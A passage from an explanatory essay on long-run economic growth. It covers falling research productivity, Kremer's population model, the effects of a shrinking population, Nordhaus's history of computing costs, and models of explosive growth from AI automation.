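An economy-wide figure could mislead if research had spread over more products. Suppose an economy goes from ten products and 1,000 researchers to a hundred products and 10,000 researchers. Each product still has 100 people improving it. If they improve it as fast as before, growth will stay the same despite the tenfold rise in researchers, even though ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products and industries, where this explanation doesn't apply.

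The best-known example is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in agriculture, in most of the medical examples studied and, on average, within firms.

The fall in research productivity can be turned into an estimate of φ, the returns to past ideas. If ψ, the returns to researchers, is 1, then

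1 − φ = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of technology

For the whole economy, technology grew by about 1.65 percent a year, so 1 − φ is 5.1 ÷ 1.65, or 3.1.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s to 2000s | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Agriculture, American research | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Agriculture, world research | 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3 |
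| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |

The last column shows how much harder further gains become as technology improves. In the whole economy, each doubling of technology means that the next 1 percent gain takes about 8.6 times as many researchers. In chips, it takes only about 15 percent more. Research productivity still fell faster in chips because chips went through more than twenty doublings, while technology in the whole economy went through fewer than two.

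The number of Americans grew by about 1.2 percent a year over the period, which accounts for less than a third of the 4.3 percent annual growth in research effort. The rest came from devoting a larger share of the economy to research, which can't continue forever. If the share stopped rising and the population grew by 1 percent a year, a value of 3.1 would imply long-run technology growth of only about 0.3 percent a year. Davidson draws a similar conclusion from models of this kind, and thinks slower population growth makes stagnation highly plausible.

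### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Perhaps a researcher who adds a fixed amount to technology is doing as well as ever, even though that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. The objection is fair, but it explains only a small part of the fall in research productivity. American technology rose about 3.3-fold over the period, so research productivity would have fallen 3.3-fold if every researcher had kept adding the same absolute amount. It fell 41-fold, so each researcher's absolute contribution shrank to about a twelfth of its earlier size.

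The measure of effort is more doubtful. In the 1930s, much invention took place in workshops, farms and small firms that did not record it as research. If statisticians now count a larger share of the work, true effort rose less than 23-fold and ideas have not become as hard to find as estimated. But American firms also use foreign inventions, and research abroad has grown quickly, so American spending may understate the growth in effort behind American productivity.

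The choice of products could also exaggerate the decline in research productivity. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggested that most industries improve quickly at first and then level off. If so, anyone who follows the same industry for decades will see its research productivity fall, while newer industries are still improving quickly. Christiano replied that chips, batteries, farming and manufacturing had improved fairly steadily for decades. Both can be true if industries keep adding researchers to maintain the pace, which is what Bloom and colleagues found in chips.

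*Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* accepts that research effort and productivity growth have diverged, but argues that this doesn't show why. People may have found the easy ideas already, or new researchers may have to learn more before they can contribute. Science may also have become less well organised, in which case better institutions could reverse some of the fall in research productivity.

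Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have instead become harder to sell. Researchers may be as inventive as ever while something prevents their inventions from raising productivity. A 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, supports part of this. It followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little evidence of a general fall in high-quality patenting. The part of firms' growth unrelated to patents had declined.

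This is the most serious challenge to the usual reading of the 41-fold fall, but patents are an uncertain measure of ideas because changes in the law and in companies' legal tactics affect how many they file. Which link has weakened may not matter much for forecasting growth, since more research produces little extra growth either way, but it matters more for history. If the modern figure partly reflects problems in modern markets, it is a poor guide to how hard early farmers found it to improve a plough.

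### Back to Kremer's condition

In Kremer's model, population growth accelerates only if the exponent

B = ψ − (1 − φ) × land's share of output

is above zero. He estimated 1 − φ at 0.6, about a fifth of the figure from Bloom and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from how they measure research effort. Kremer had effort growing with population, at 1 percent a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues have it growing by 4.3 percent. The more effort went into the same progress, the harder ideas must have been to find.

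The table shows what different estimates imply when ψ is 1. The first row gives the American figure recalculated as if effort had grown only as fast as the American population.

| Estimate of 1 − φ | B if land's share is one-third | B if land's share is one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (American economy, effort grows with population) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2.2 (agriculture, American research) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
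| 3.1 (American economy, Bloom and colleagues) | −0.03 | 0.7 |
| 3.3 (agriculture, world research) | −0.1 | 0.7 |

With a land share of one-third, the estimate for the whole American economy implies almost no acceleration, so population grows roughly exponentially, while a share of one-tenth still gives strong acceleration. If ψ is 0.75, as Jones assumed, the estimate of 1 − φ falls to about 2.4, but the results hardly change. The exponent is about −0.1 with the larger land share and 0.5 with the smaller.

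Garfinkel's doubt about whether the model still predicts hyperbolic growth with newer data depends on this calculation. The population figures can't establish an early acceleration on their own, and if equally reasonable estimates turn Kremer's curve into an exponential, the theory gives much less support for one.

A land share of one-third suits farming societies better, because most of their output came from the soil. One-tenth is closer to a modern economy, but there extra output no longer leads to extra people, so the loop is broken despite the favourable exponent. Ideas becoming harder to find is therefore a bigger problem for Kremer's account of the past than it appears from the second column.

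The argument is weakest where it applies a twentieth-century φ to ancient farmers. Laboratories may face steeper diminishing returns than people who improved crops by trial and error, and the estimates for agriculture alone range from mild acceleration to none. The first row is closest to Kremer's equation, which counts people instead of researchers. But it assumes that the huge expansion of organised research contributed nothing, so it probably makes ideas look easier to find than they are. Modern data are compatible with an early acceleration but give little reason to expect one.

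### From ideas to output

New technology still raises output in the richest countries, at a pace that has changed little for more than a century. Davidson estimates that income per person at the frontier has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up and some recent signs of a slowdown. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and about 2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. The recent rate is close to the average since 1947, so it looks more like a recovery than the start of an acceleration.

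World output grew faster, but much of that growth had little to do with new ideas. Roodman puts it at 3.6 percent a year in the 2010s, of which population growth supplied about 1.1 percentage points. If income per person in the rest of the world had grown only at the long-run American rate of 1.7 percent, world output would have grown 2.8 percent a year. The remaining 0.8 points, a little over a fifth of the total, came from poorer countries catching up. This division is rough because it uses one country to represent the frontier, but it shows why GWP growth is a poor measure of how fast people are inventing things.

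Countries can catch up very fast, because they can adopt in decades what others took two centuries to invent. Catching up helps explain why world growth stayed well above frontier growth after 1950, but it slows as the gap closes. With no population growth and no catching up, world growth would fall from the 3.6 percent of the 2010s to 1.7 percent, even if the frontier kept growing at its old pace. Keeping that pace has so far required an ever larger research effort.

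### If population shrinks

Most growth models assume that population will grow or stay constant. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines what happens if it falls instead. In standard models, living standards then stop rising while the population gradually disappears. A constant population would keep improving technology without limit.

This is because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If women everywhere averaged 1.5 births, each generation would be about 30 percent smaller than the last, and population would eventually fall by about 1.1 percent a year. If we round that to 1 percent, the total person-years lived from now on would equal 100 years at today's population. If the share of people doing research stayed the same and ψ were 1, all future research would amount to 100 years of work at today's scale.

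The table gives the final level of technology as a multiple of today's, assuming that it starts out growing by 1 percent a year.

| Returns to past ideas (φ) | Population falls 0.5% a year | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 (Kremer's estimate) | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| −2.1 (American economy, Bloom and colleagues) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

In the bottom-right case, technology improves by 42 percent in the first century and by only another 11 percent after that. A constant population would reach that final level after 100 years and would have about three times today's technology after a thousand. Technology has a ceiling under a falling population even when φ is 1.

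Jones also considers a society that chooses the best policies for its own and later generations. Its population can still vanish if it waits too long to adopt them. In the model's other outcome, the population keeps growing and living standards rise exponentially.

Japan's working-age population has been shrinking for decades. "The Wealth of Working Nations", by Fernández-Villaverde and two co-authors, divides output by the number of working-age adults instead of the whole population. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult rose by 31.9 percent in Japan and 29.5 percent in the United States. This is good evidence that a country can shrink without its workers falling behind. It doesn't test Jones's argument, because Japan could use ideas from a world whose population was still growing, and the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

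Income per person can still rise slowly past the ceiling as the population shrinks, because each person has more land. With land's share of output at one-tenth, the extra land per person from a population decline of 1 percent a year would raise income per person by only a little over 0.1 percent a year.

A more important reply is that the world uses only a small part of its talent. Many people who could do research never get the education or the chance, and by UNESCO's counts the United States has well over ten times as many researchers per person as India. China and India each have more people than all the rich countries that did most of the twentieth century's research combined. As they train more scientists, the number of researchers could keep rising long after world population peaks. A shrinking population can also become better educated. *What will society look like after the world's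 population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes a study by Samir KC that projects population and human capital in 200 countries and territories up to 2300.

This reserve is large enough to matter for the rest of the century, but it is finite. Even if the share of people doing research could rise tenfold worldwide, research effort growing at its past rate of 4.3 percent a year would use up the increase in about 54 years if population stayed constant, and sooner if it fell. Using the reserve all at once would raise the ceiling on technology but not remove it. In the bottom right-hand case of the table, quadrupling the number of researchers immediately raises the final level of technology from 1.6 to 2.3 times today's. For technology to keep improving without limit, births would have to recover or machines would have to take over a growing part of the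 research.

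## The cost of computing since 1850: industrial pace or Moore's law?

The price of computing matters if machines are to do research that a shrinking population no longer can. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) found that progress in computing sped up sharply in the mid-1940s, from about the pace of ordinary industry to about the pace of Moore's law, which nobody stated until 1965.

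### How Nordhaus compared clerks with computers

To compare clerks, adding machines and modern computers, Nordhaus set the speed of a person calculating by hand at 1. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds works at about this speed. A machine rated at 100 is 100 times as fast.

No single test covers the whole period, because early machines could do little except add. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time needed for an addition. For the next three decades he relied largely on a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines calculating speed with memory, the length of the numbers a machine handles, and the time it takes to get data in and out. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which measure how fast a computer runs standard programs such as chess or file compression. He linked these measures into a single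 series using ratings relative to well-known reference machines.

Nordhaus counted the cost of both owning and running a machine. He assumed 10 percent interest after inflation, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. On those assumptions, a $1,000 machine costs $200 a year to own, or 10 cents per hour of use. He added estimated operating costs and divided the total by the amount of computation to get the cost per computation.

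To compare clerks with machines, he used a test published in 1909 by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines. A clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand, but only a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which made the machine six times as fast. Burroughs was trying to sell the machines, so the true advantage was probably no larger.

A chain of measures can drift because small errors at each link multiply. To check for this, Nordhaus's colleague Ray Fair timed an ordinary Dell computer, which did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Nordhaus put these times into a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which more memory and longer numbers also raise the score. The result was 470 billion times manual speed. The chained index gave 410 billion, and the 15 percent difference is trivial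 compared with the total increase.

The check still depends on Moravec's formula, however. The Dell was only about 22 billion times as fast as a person at addition. The rest of its rating comes from multiplication, memory and the length of its numbers. Counting only additions would lower the growth rate of computing power since the war by about 5 percentage points a year, but growth would still be extremely fast.

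### Slow progress before the war

The table gives Nordhaus's median figures for each period. The cost is for a million units of computation, which would take a person 278 hours by hand.

| Period | Speed (manual = 1) | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual calculation | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | – |
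| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.00059 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.000047 |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 0.000000021 |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | 0.00000000014 |

The cost for the 1950s is missing because the printed figure, $76.40, is almost certainly a misprint. It would mean that computing became three times as expensive after the 1940s, but the growth rates Nordhaus calculated from the same data show the cost falling by 39 percent a year. A figure of 76 cents would fit those rates.

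Between manual calculation and the machines of 1900–1939, speed rose 18-fold, but the cost of a given amount of computation fell only fivefold, or about 2 percent a year. Because wages were rising, the hours of work needed to pay for it fell ninefold, or about 3 percent a year. Nordhaus puts the overall prewar gain at around 3 percent a year, which he thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. His earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), had put the prewar gain at only about 1.5 percent.

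He also fitted a line to the logarithm of cost for the individual machines, letting its slope change at set dates. He estimated that cost fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the true rate could plausibly be between a fall of 2.6 percent and a rise of 1.4 percent. We can't distinguish the prewar trend from zero, or rule out the 2 percent annual fall that the medians suggest.

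Progress was slow partly because a person still had to enter every number. An adding machine that made a clerk six times as fast could cut the labour in a calculation by a factor of six at most, however cheap the machine became. A skilled abacus user could even beat an electric calculator. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added sets of 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan averaged 120.

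Calculators nevertheless sold very well. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 8,200 computing devices by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, not counting abacuses. That total grew more than a hundredfold in twenty years, while the cost of computing hardly changed. Anyone who judged the technology by its sales would have thought it was improving much faster than it was.

### The break around 1944

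Nordhaus found that 1944 best divides the record into two trends. Neighbouring years fit almost as well, and his 2002 draft had placed the break around 1940, so the evidence for a break in the 1940s is stronger than the evidence for any exact year.

The rates after the break are so high that ordinary percentages become awkward, because a price can't fall by more than 100 percent. Nordhaus uses logarithmic growth rates, which measure the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. For small changes, these nearly equal ordinary percentages. A logarithmic fall of 35 percent a year halves the cost every two years, and a fall of 69 percent halves it every year. All rates for computing from here on are logarithmic.

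| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Over longer stretches, the cost fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that.

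In the 1940s, engineers moved from mechanical parts to relays and then to vacuum tubes, which switch on and off with no moving parts. They also developed the stored program, a list of instructions that a machine keeps in its memory and carries out by itself, so the operator no longer had to take part in every step. A typical calculating machine of 1900–1939 ran at less than one cycle a second, while a typical machine of the 1940s ran at 25,000.

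After the break, computing's rate of improvement jumped to 45 percent a year, sank to half that over the next three decades, and then jumped again. By these figures, computing became about two million times cheaper between 1945 and 1985, yet it was improving more slowly at the end of that period than at the beginning. In hyperbolic growth, the rate should have risen as the total rose. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

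### Moore's law came later

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. People often quote 18 months instead, and Nordhaus attributes that figure to Moore. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an essay by the investor Steve Jurvetson, points out that Moore never gave that figure.

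Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is a logarithmic rate of 35 percent a year, very close to the 37 percent a year at which the cost of computing fell between 1945 and 1980. The cost of computing therefore fell at about the pace of Moore's law for two decades before Moore wrote about it. For most of that time, the integrated circuits he described did not exist or had barely reached the market.

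Moore predicted how many components would fit on a chip, not how fast a computer would run or how much a calculation would cost. By Nordhaus's figures, computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law implied. Smaller transistors switched faster, and designers found ways to get more out of each chip, such as starting one instruction before the previous one had finished.

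The rapid fall in the cost of computing began with other technology, so it could continue even if Moore's law slows. But engineers would have to find another source of gains, and the record since 2005 shows that this does not happen automatically.

### How reliable the early figures are

Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the performance and the price figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Many could not multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition.

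Errors of that size make the prewar rate very uncertain. The cost fell about fivefold over roughly 70 years. If the fivefold figure is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate was between 0.7 and 3.9 percent a year. But at the postwar rate of 37 percent a year, the cost would have fallen nearly 200 billion-fold over the same period. No plausible error in the data could account for so large a difference, so the acceleration is far more certain than the prewar rate.

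The postwar rate depends on the measure. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's index and by 52 percent on a benchmark designed for personal computers. Official American price indexes for computers fell much more slowly, by around 20 percent a year between 1969 and 2004. This is partly because they cover the whole computer, and the drives, case and software did not get cheaper nearly as fast as the processor. In late 2005, the processor accounted for only $218 of the price of an $809 Dell computer. But even the official rate is several times as fast as any before the war.

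Another bias works in the opposite direction. Modern computers do things that no adding machine could do at any price, such as simulating a car crash. Nordhaus includes such tasks only in his benchmarks for recent machines. An index that counted them from the beginning would show an even larger fall in cost.

### The smoother curves of Moravec and Kurzweil

Two widely copied charts instead give the impression that computing was already improving quickly in 1900. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, plots the computing power that $1,000 would buy. He reports that machines raised the speed of calculation a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, and that a millionfold increase followed between 1940 and 1980. Nordhaus finds that the best prewar machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

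Where Nordhaus's and Moravec's figures disagree, Nordhaus's are the better guide. He started with Moravec's data but went back to the original sources because, according to his 2002 draft, the data had little documentation and some of it was inaccurate.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) uses 49 machines, of which only five date from before 1939. The first is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which Kurzweil dates to 1900. Babbage designed it in the 1830s but never built it, so its speed and price can only be guessed. Another is a tabulator of the type Herman Hollerith developed for the American census. In an 1889 test, Hollerith's machine processed a card about every two seconds, but it could only count people in categories. With so few early points, rating one machine too generously or too harshly can change the whole slope.

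Kurzweil then fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve that can bend only a few times and never has a sharp corner. If the real trend changed suddenly in the 1940s, the curve would spread the change over several decades. His choice of periods has the same effect. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* has computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. The first period includes several years of electronic computers. By Nordhaus's rates, 35 years at 0.6 percent and five years at 45 percent average 6 percent a year, ten times the prewar trend. Kurzweil's doubling time implies 23 percent, so most of the difference from the prewar trend must come from the machines he chose and how he rated them.

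Starting in 1900 also shortens the flat part of the record. Nordhaus starts in 1850, when nearly everyone still calculated by hand, and he includes ordinary machines as well as outstanding ones. Jurvetson, whose essay extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023, plots only the best machines of their day and mentions that thousands of others lie below the line. That is a reasonable way to show what was possible, but it is less useful for estimating what a typical office paid for a calculation.

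The table compares the yearly improvement in each series. The last row shows a series by Rieber and Muehlhauser, described in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015).

| Series | Before the mid-century | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 0.6% (before 1945) | 37% (1945–80), 64% (after 1980) |
| Moravec | 17% (1900–40) | 35% (1940–80) |
| Kurzweil | 23% (1910–50) | 35% (1950–66), 69% (after 1966) |
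| Rieber and Muehlhauser | 12% (before the 1940s) | 46% (since 1940) |

The series agree fairly well about the decades after the war. In Moravec's series, computing power doubles every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s and every year by the 1990s, which is close to Nordhaus's averages. The series disagree mainly about the earlier decades, for which AI Impacts calls growth "ambiguous and small". The three faster prewar figures are not independent, because Kurzweil's sources include Moravec's data, and Rieber and Muehlhauser extended a series that came largely from Moravec. Even so, all of these series show a large increase in the growth rate, though the break looks gentler in the smooth curves.

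Kurzweil believes that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and he offers a feedback loop to explain it. Better knowledge of how to build computers makes them more powerful, and more powerful computers help people gain that knowledge faster. The resources that people put into computing also grow exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) he gives a formula that he says matches the twentieth century:

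calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

This growth is superexponential, but it never reaches infinity. In Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar grows by 17 percent a year in 1900, 31 percent in 1950 and 58 percent in 2000. He also wrote down hyperbolic equations, which do reach infinity, but set them aside because infinite knowledge seemed hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

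The loop is plausible for modern chips, which engineers could not design without computers, but much less plausible for 1900, when adding machines contributed little to the design of better ones. If the loop started working only when computers became useful to the people who built them, progress should have been slow at first and then abruptly faster, which is closer to what Nordhaus found.

### Computing costs since 2000

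Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They compared the prices of processors with their benchmark scores, then did the same for graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. People first bought these chips for video games and later used them for AI. The table converts their rates from base-10 logarithms to the natural logarithms that Nordhaus used.

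| Period | Fall in cost per year, ordinary processors | Fall in cost per year, graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 45% | – |
| 2005–15 | 21% | 33% (from 2006) |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 19% |

The cost of computing on ordinary processors almost stopped falling. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When this stopped being true, clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only if a program can divide its work between them.

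The average of 3 percent for 2015–22 combines very different results. The cost of running many whole-number tasks side by side still fell by about 12 percent a year, while the cost of a single task using decimal arithmetic rose by about 14 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users of decimal arithmetic may have pushed up prices, and that the pandemic worsened the problem from 2020.

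The cost of computing on graphics processors fell faster, by 19 percent a year, but at that rate it halves about every 3.7 years, which is slower than in any decade between 1945 and 2006. AI Impacts found a similar rate for the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017, when the cost was on course to fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or by 14 to 23 percent a year.

How fast computing as a whole became cheaper depends on how much work moved to graphics processors. Nobody has good figures for that, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. The combined cost fell by about 4 percent a year after 2015 if graphics processors did only 5 percent of the work by the end of the period, and by 19 percent a year if they did half. Renting computing power from cloud companies also became cheaper, most rapidly around late 2013 and more slowly from the middle of the decade.

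These rates are not strictly comparable with Nordhaus's, because he priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. But this difference is unlikely to explain the slowdown, since Coyle and Hampton's rates for the same kinds of chip fall sharply after 2005.

The slowdown is a serious problem for Kurzweil's formula, which implies that the number of calculations $1,000 buys rose about 56,000-fold between 2006 and 2022. By Coyle and Hampton's rates, computing on graphics processors became only about 70 times cheaper over the same period.

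Jurvetson nevertheless writes that computing power per dollar has doubled every year for 35 years, and recommends planning for another 20 years on the same trend. His chart moves from ordinary processors to graphics processors and then to chips designed only for AI. These include Nvidia's H100, whose design favours calculations with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit calculation is far less precise than a 32-bit one and needs much less circuitry. Counting the two as equal makes performance appear to leap when chips switch from 32-bit to 8-bit calculations, even though 32-bit calculations have not become any cheaper. If AI models work just as well with 8-bit numbers, the gain is real for AI, but not for every kind of computing.

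Coyle and Hampton measured graphics processors on 32-bit calculations throughout. They reported similar trends at lower precision, so the choice of precision matters mainly when a series switches from one to the other. They thought the fall in cost might speed up again as cloud computing and new AI models spread. Their figures end in 2022, before most of the boom in AI chips.

### A break in one technology and the growth of the world economy

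Computing shows that a growth rate can jump within a few years, with little sign of acceleration beforehand, and then stay high for decades. It also shows that a smooth curve through a few early points can hide such a jump, and the sparse, smoothed estimates of ancient population could hide one too. This makes a one-off transition in world growth around the Industrial Revolution easier to believe, but it is not evidence that one happened, because the break in computing came well over a century later.

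Computing is an unusual technology. Nordhaus compares it with electricity, whose price fell by 6 percent a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction. The price of computing power fell by 47 percent a year relative to wages in the six decades after World War II. He knows of no other product with gains on this scale. Total growth may barely change if one technology suddenly improves much faster while most others improve steadily.

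A technology's effect on economic growth also depends on its share of the economy. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. If capital earns a third of all income, a 45 percent yearly improvement in 0.1 percent of the capital stock adds about 0.015 percentage points to growth, which is too little to notice. A 61 percent improvement in 2.3 percent of it adds nearly half a point. This rough calculation shows why the sharpest break in the record of any technology had almost no visible effect on growth for decades.

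Even a contribution of half a point a year from computing did not permanently lift growth in American income per person above its long-run rate of 1.7 percent. Perhaps computing made up for slower progress elsewhere, which would fit the evidence that research productivity has fallen in many fields.

Extra computing also becomes less valuable as it grows more plentiful. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available for each hour of work in the United States was about a thousandth of one person's calculating speed in 1900, about equal to it by mid-century, and a trillion times that by 2005. Output per hour rose far less, because people did the most useful calculations first. Cheaper computing would have a much larger effect on growth if it could replace workers, since labour accounts for a far larger share of production than computers do.

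## Can machines take the place of people in the loop?

In rich societies, extra output no longer leads to extra people, but it could pay for machines that do people's work. Davidson argued in 2021 that AI that could replace workers would restart the old feedback loop, because a richer society could buy more AI workers and have some of them do research. He defined explosive growth as GWP rising by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate, and judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

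### Output that buys workers

In Davidson's simplest case, a company announces robots that can do any job for less than a person would charge. The supply of labour then becomes

total labour = people + AI workers

Higher output can increase the number of AI workers as fast as factories can build them.

Suppose an economy has 100 AI workers and so few people that we can ignore their labour. Each AI worker produces one unit of output a year. The economy spends a fixed share of output on more AI workers at a constant price, and at first their number doubles in ten years. Suppose also that each doubling of AI workers brings enough extra research to raise technology by 20 percent, roughly what estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply for the American economy.

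| Doublings | AI workers | Technology | Output | Years until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.20 | 240 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.44 | 576 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 800 | 1.73 | 1,382 | 5.8 |

Each doubling takes five-sixths as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 60 years. If technology stayed at 1, output would grow only exponentially, doubling every ten years. If the number of workers stayed at 100, technology would improve by smaller and smaller percentages.

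Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the general condition for acceleration. In the symbols used earlier for Kremer's model, it is

β + ψ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of everything that output can buy. The second term measures how far extra research raises technology, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 0.32, based on work by Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68.

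If people do the work and their number stays constant, output can buy more capital but not more labour. β is then about one-third and the total about 0.65, which is too low for hyperbolic growth. If AI can do all the work, duplicating every factory and its AI workers doubles output, so β is 1 and the total is 1.32. This calculation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that objection fails here.

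Limited land could still keep growth from accelerating. Kremer's condition applies again, with machines in place of people. If land and other fixed resources earn a tenth of all income, the total is 1.22 and growth accelerates, but if they earn a third, the total is 0.99 and it doesn't. A tenth is closer to the share in a modern economy, but landowners might collect a much larger share if machines became a thousand times more plentiful while land did not.

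This argument does not depend on the long acceleration before 1800, because Davidson also makes it with models that economists built to explain steady modern growth. In those models, extra laptops eventually add nothing because there is nobody left to use them. If AI can replace the user as well as the laptop, the returns to capital stop diminishing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models of this kind and describes fully automated production as a state in which machines can replicate themselves.

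### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu also worked out how cheap AI workers must be for explosive growth without any technological progress, just from building more machines. In their model, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The saving rate is the share of output that the economy invests. If that rate is 20 percent, an AI system that does the work of one average American must cost less than about $15,000.

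Their estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000. They assumed that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second and priced that much computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate is so close to the limit that the true cost could easily be above or below it. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the model gives growth of only about 6 percent a year, before subtracting worn-out machines. At $1,500 per worker, it gives about 150 percent.

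Cheaper chips would help. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make it ten times cheaper in about eight years. At the pace Coyle and Hampton measured for graphics processors after 2015, the same drop would take about 12 years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the increase in chip prices that a rush to buy them would cause. It also assumes that software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

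Another difficulty is finding something for the extra workers to produce. When a population doubles, output can double because the new people need a second set of houses, farms and shops. AI workers need none of these, so the additional output has to go to the people already there. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection, but reply that giving everyone in a country the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times over, and would need no new technology if resources were plentiful.

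### Tasks that machines cannot do

If AI can do most jobs but not all of them, the remaining jobs may hold back everything else. Economists call these jobs weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily an economy can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts while the amount done of every other task stays the same:

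output is multiplied by [1 ÷ (1 − share)]^(σ/(1−σ))

The share is the fraction of the economy's costs that the automated tasks now account for.

| Elasticity (σ) | Software (2% of output) | Cognitive work (one-third) | Nine-tenths of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |

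Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19 percent, once.

Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains from nearly the same equation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nine-tenths of tasks automated, output rises 100-fold in their version and tenfold in the table. They assume that all the workers and equipment released from automated tasks move into the remaining tenth, which then has ten times the resources. Jones and Tonetti keep the resources in the remaining tasks unchanged. For cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, moving the released resources would raise the gain from 19 percent to about 78 percent.

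Some of that movement would surely happen, since a redundant accountant can learn to wire a house. But retraining would take years, and not every accountant would be good at the new work, so the true gain probably lies between the two figures. The effect on annual growth also depends on how quickly the change happens. Spread over 20 years, a 78 percent gain adds about 3 percentage points a year to growth, while a 100-fold gain adds about 26.

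### How fast the last tasks disappear

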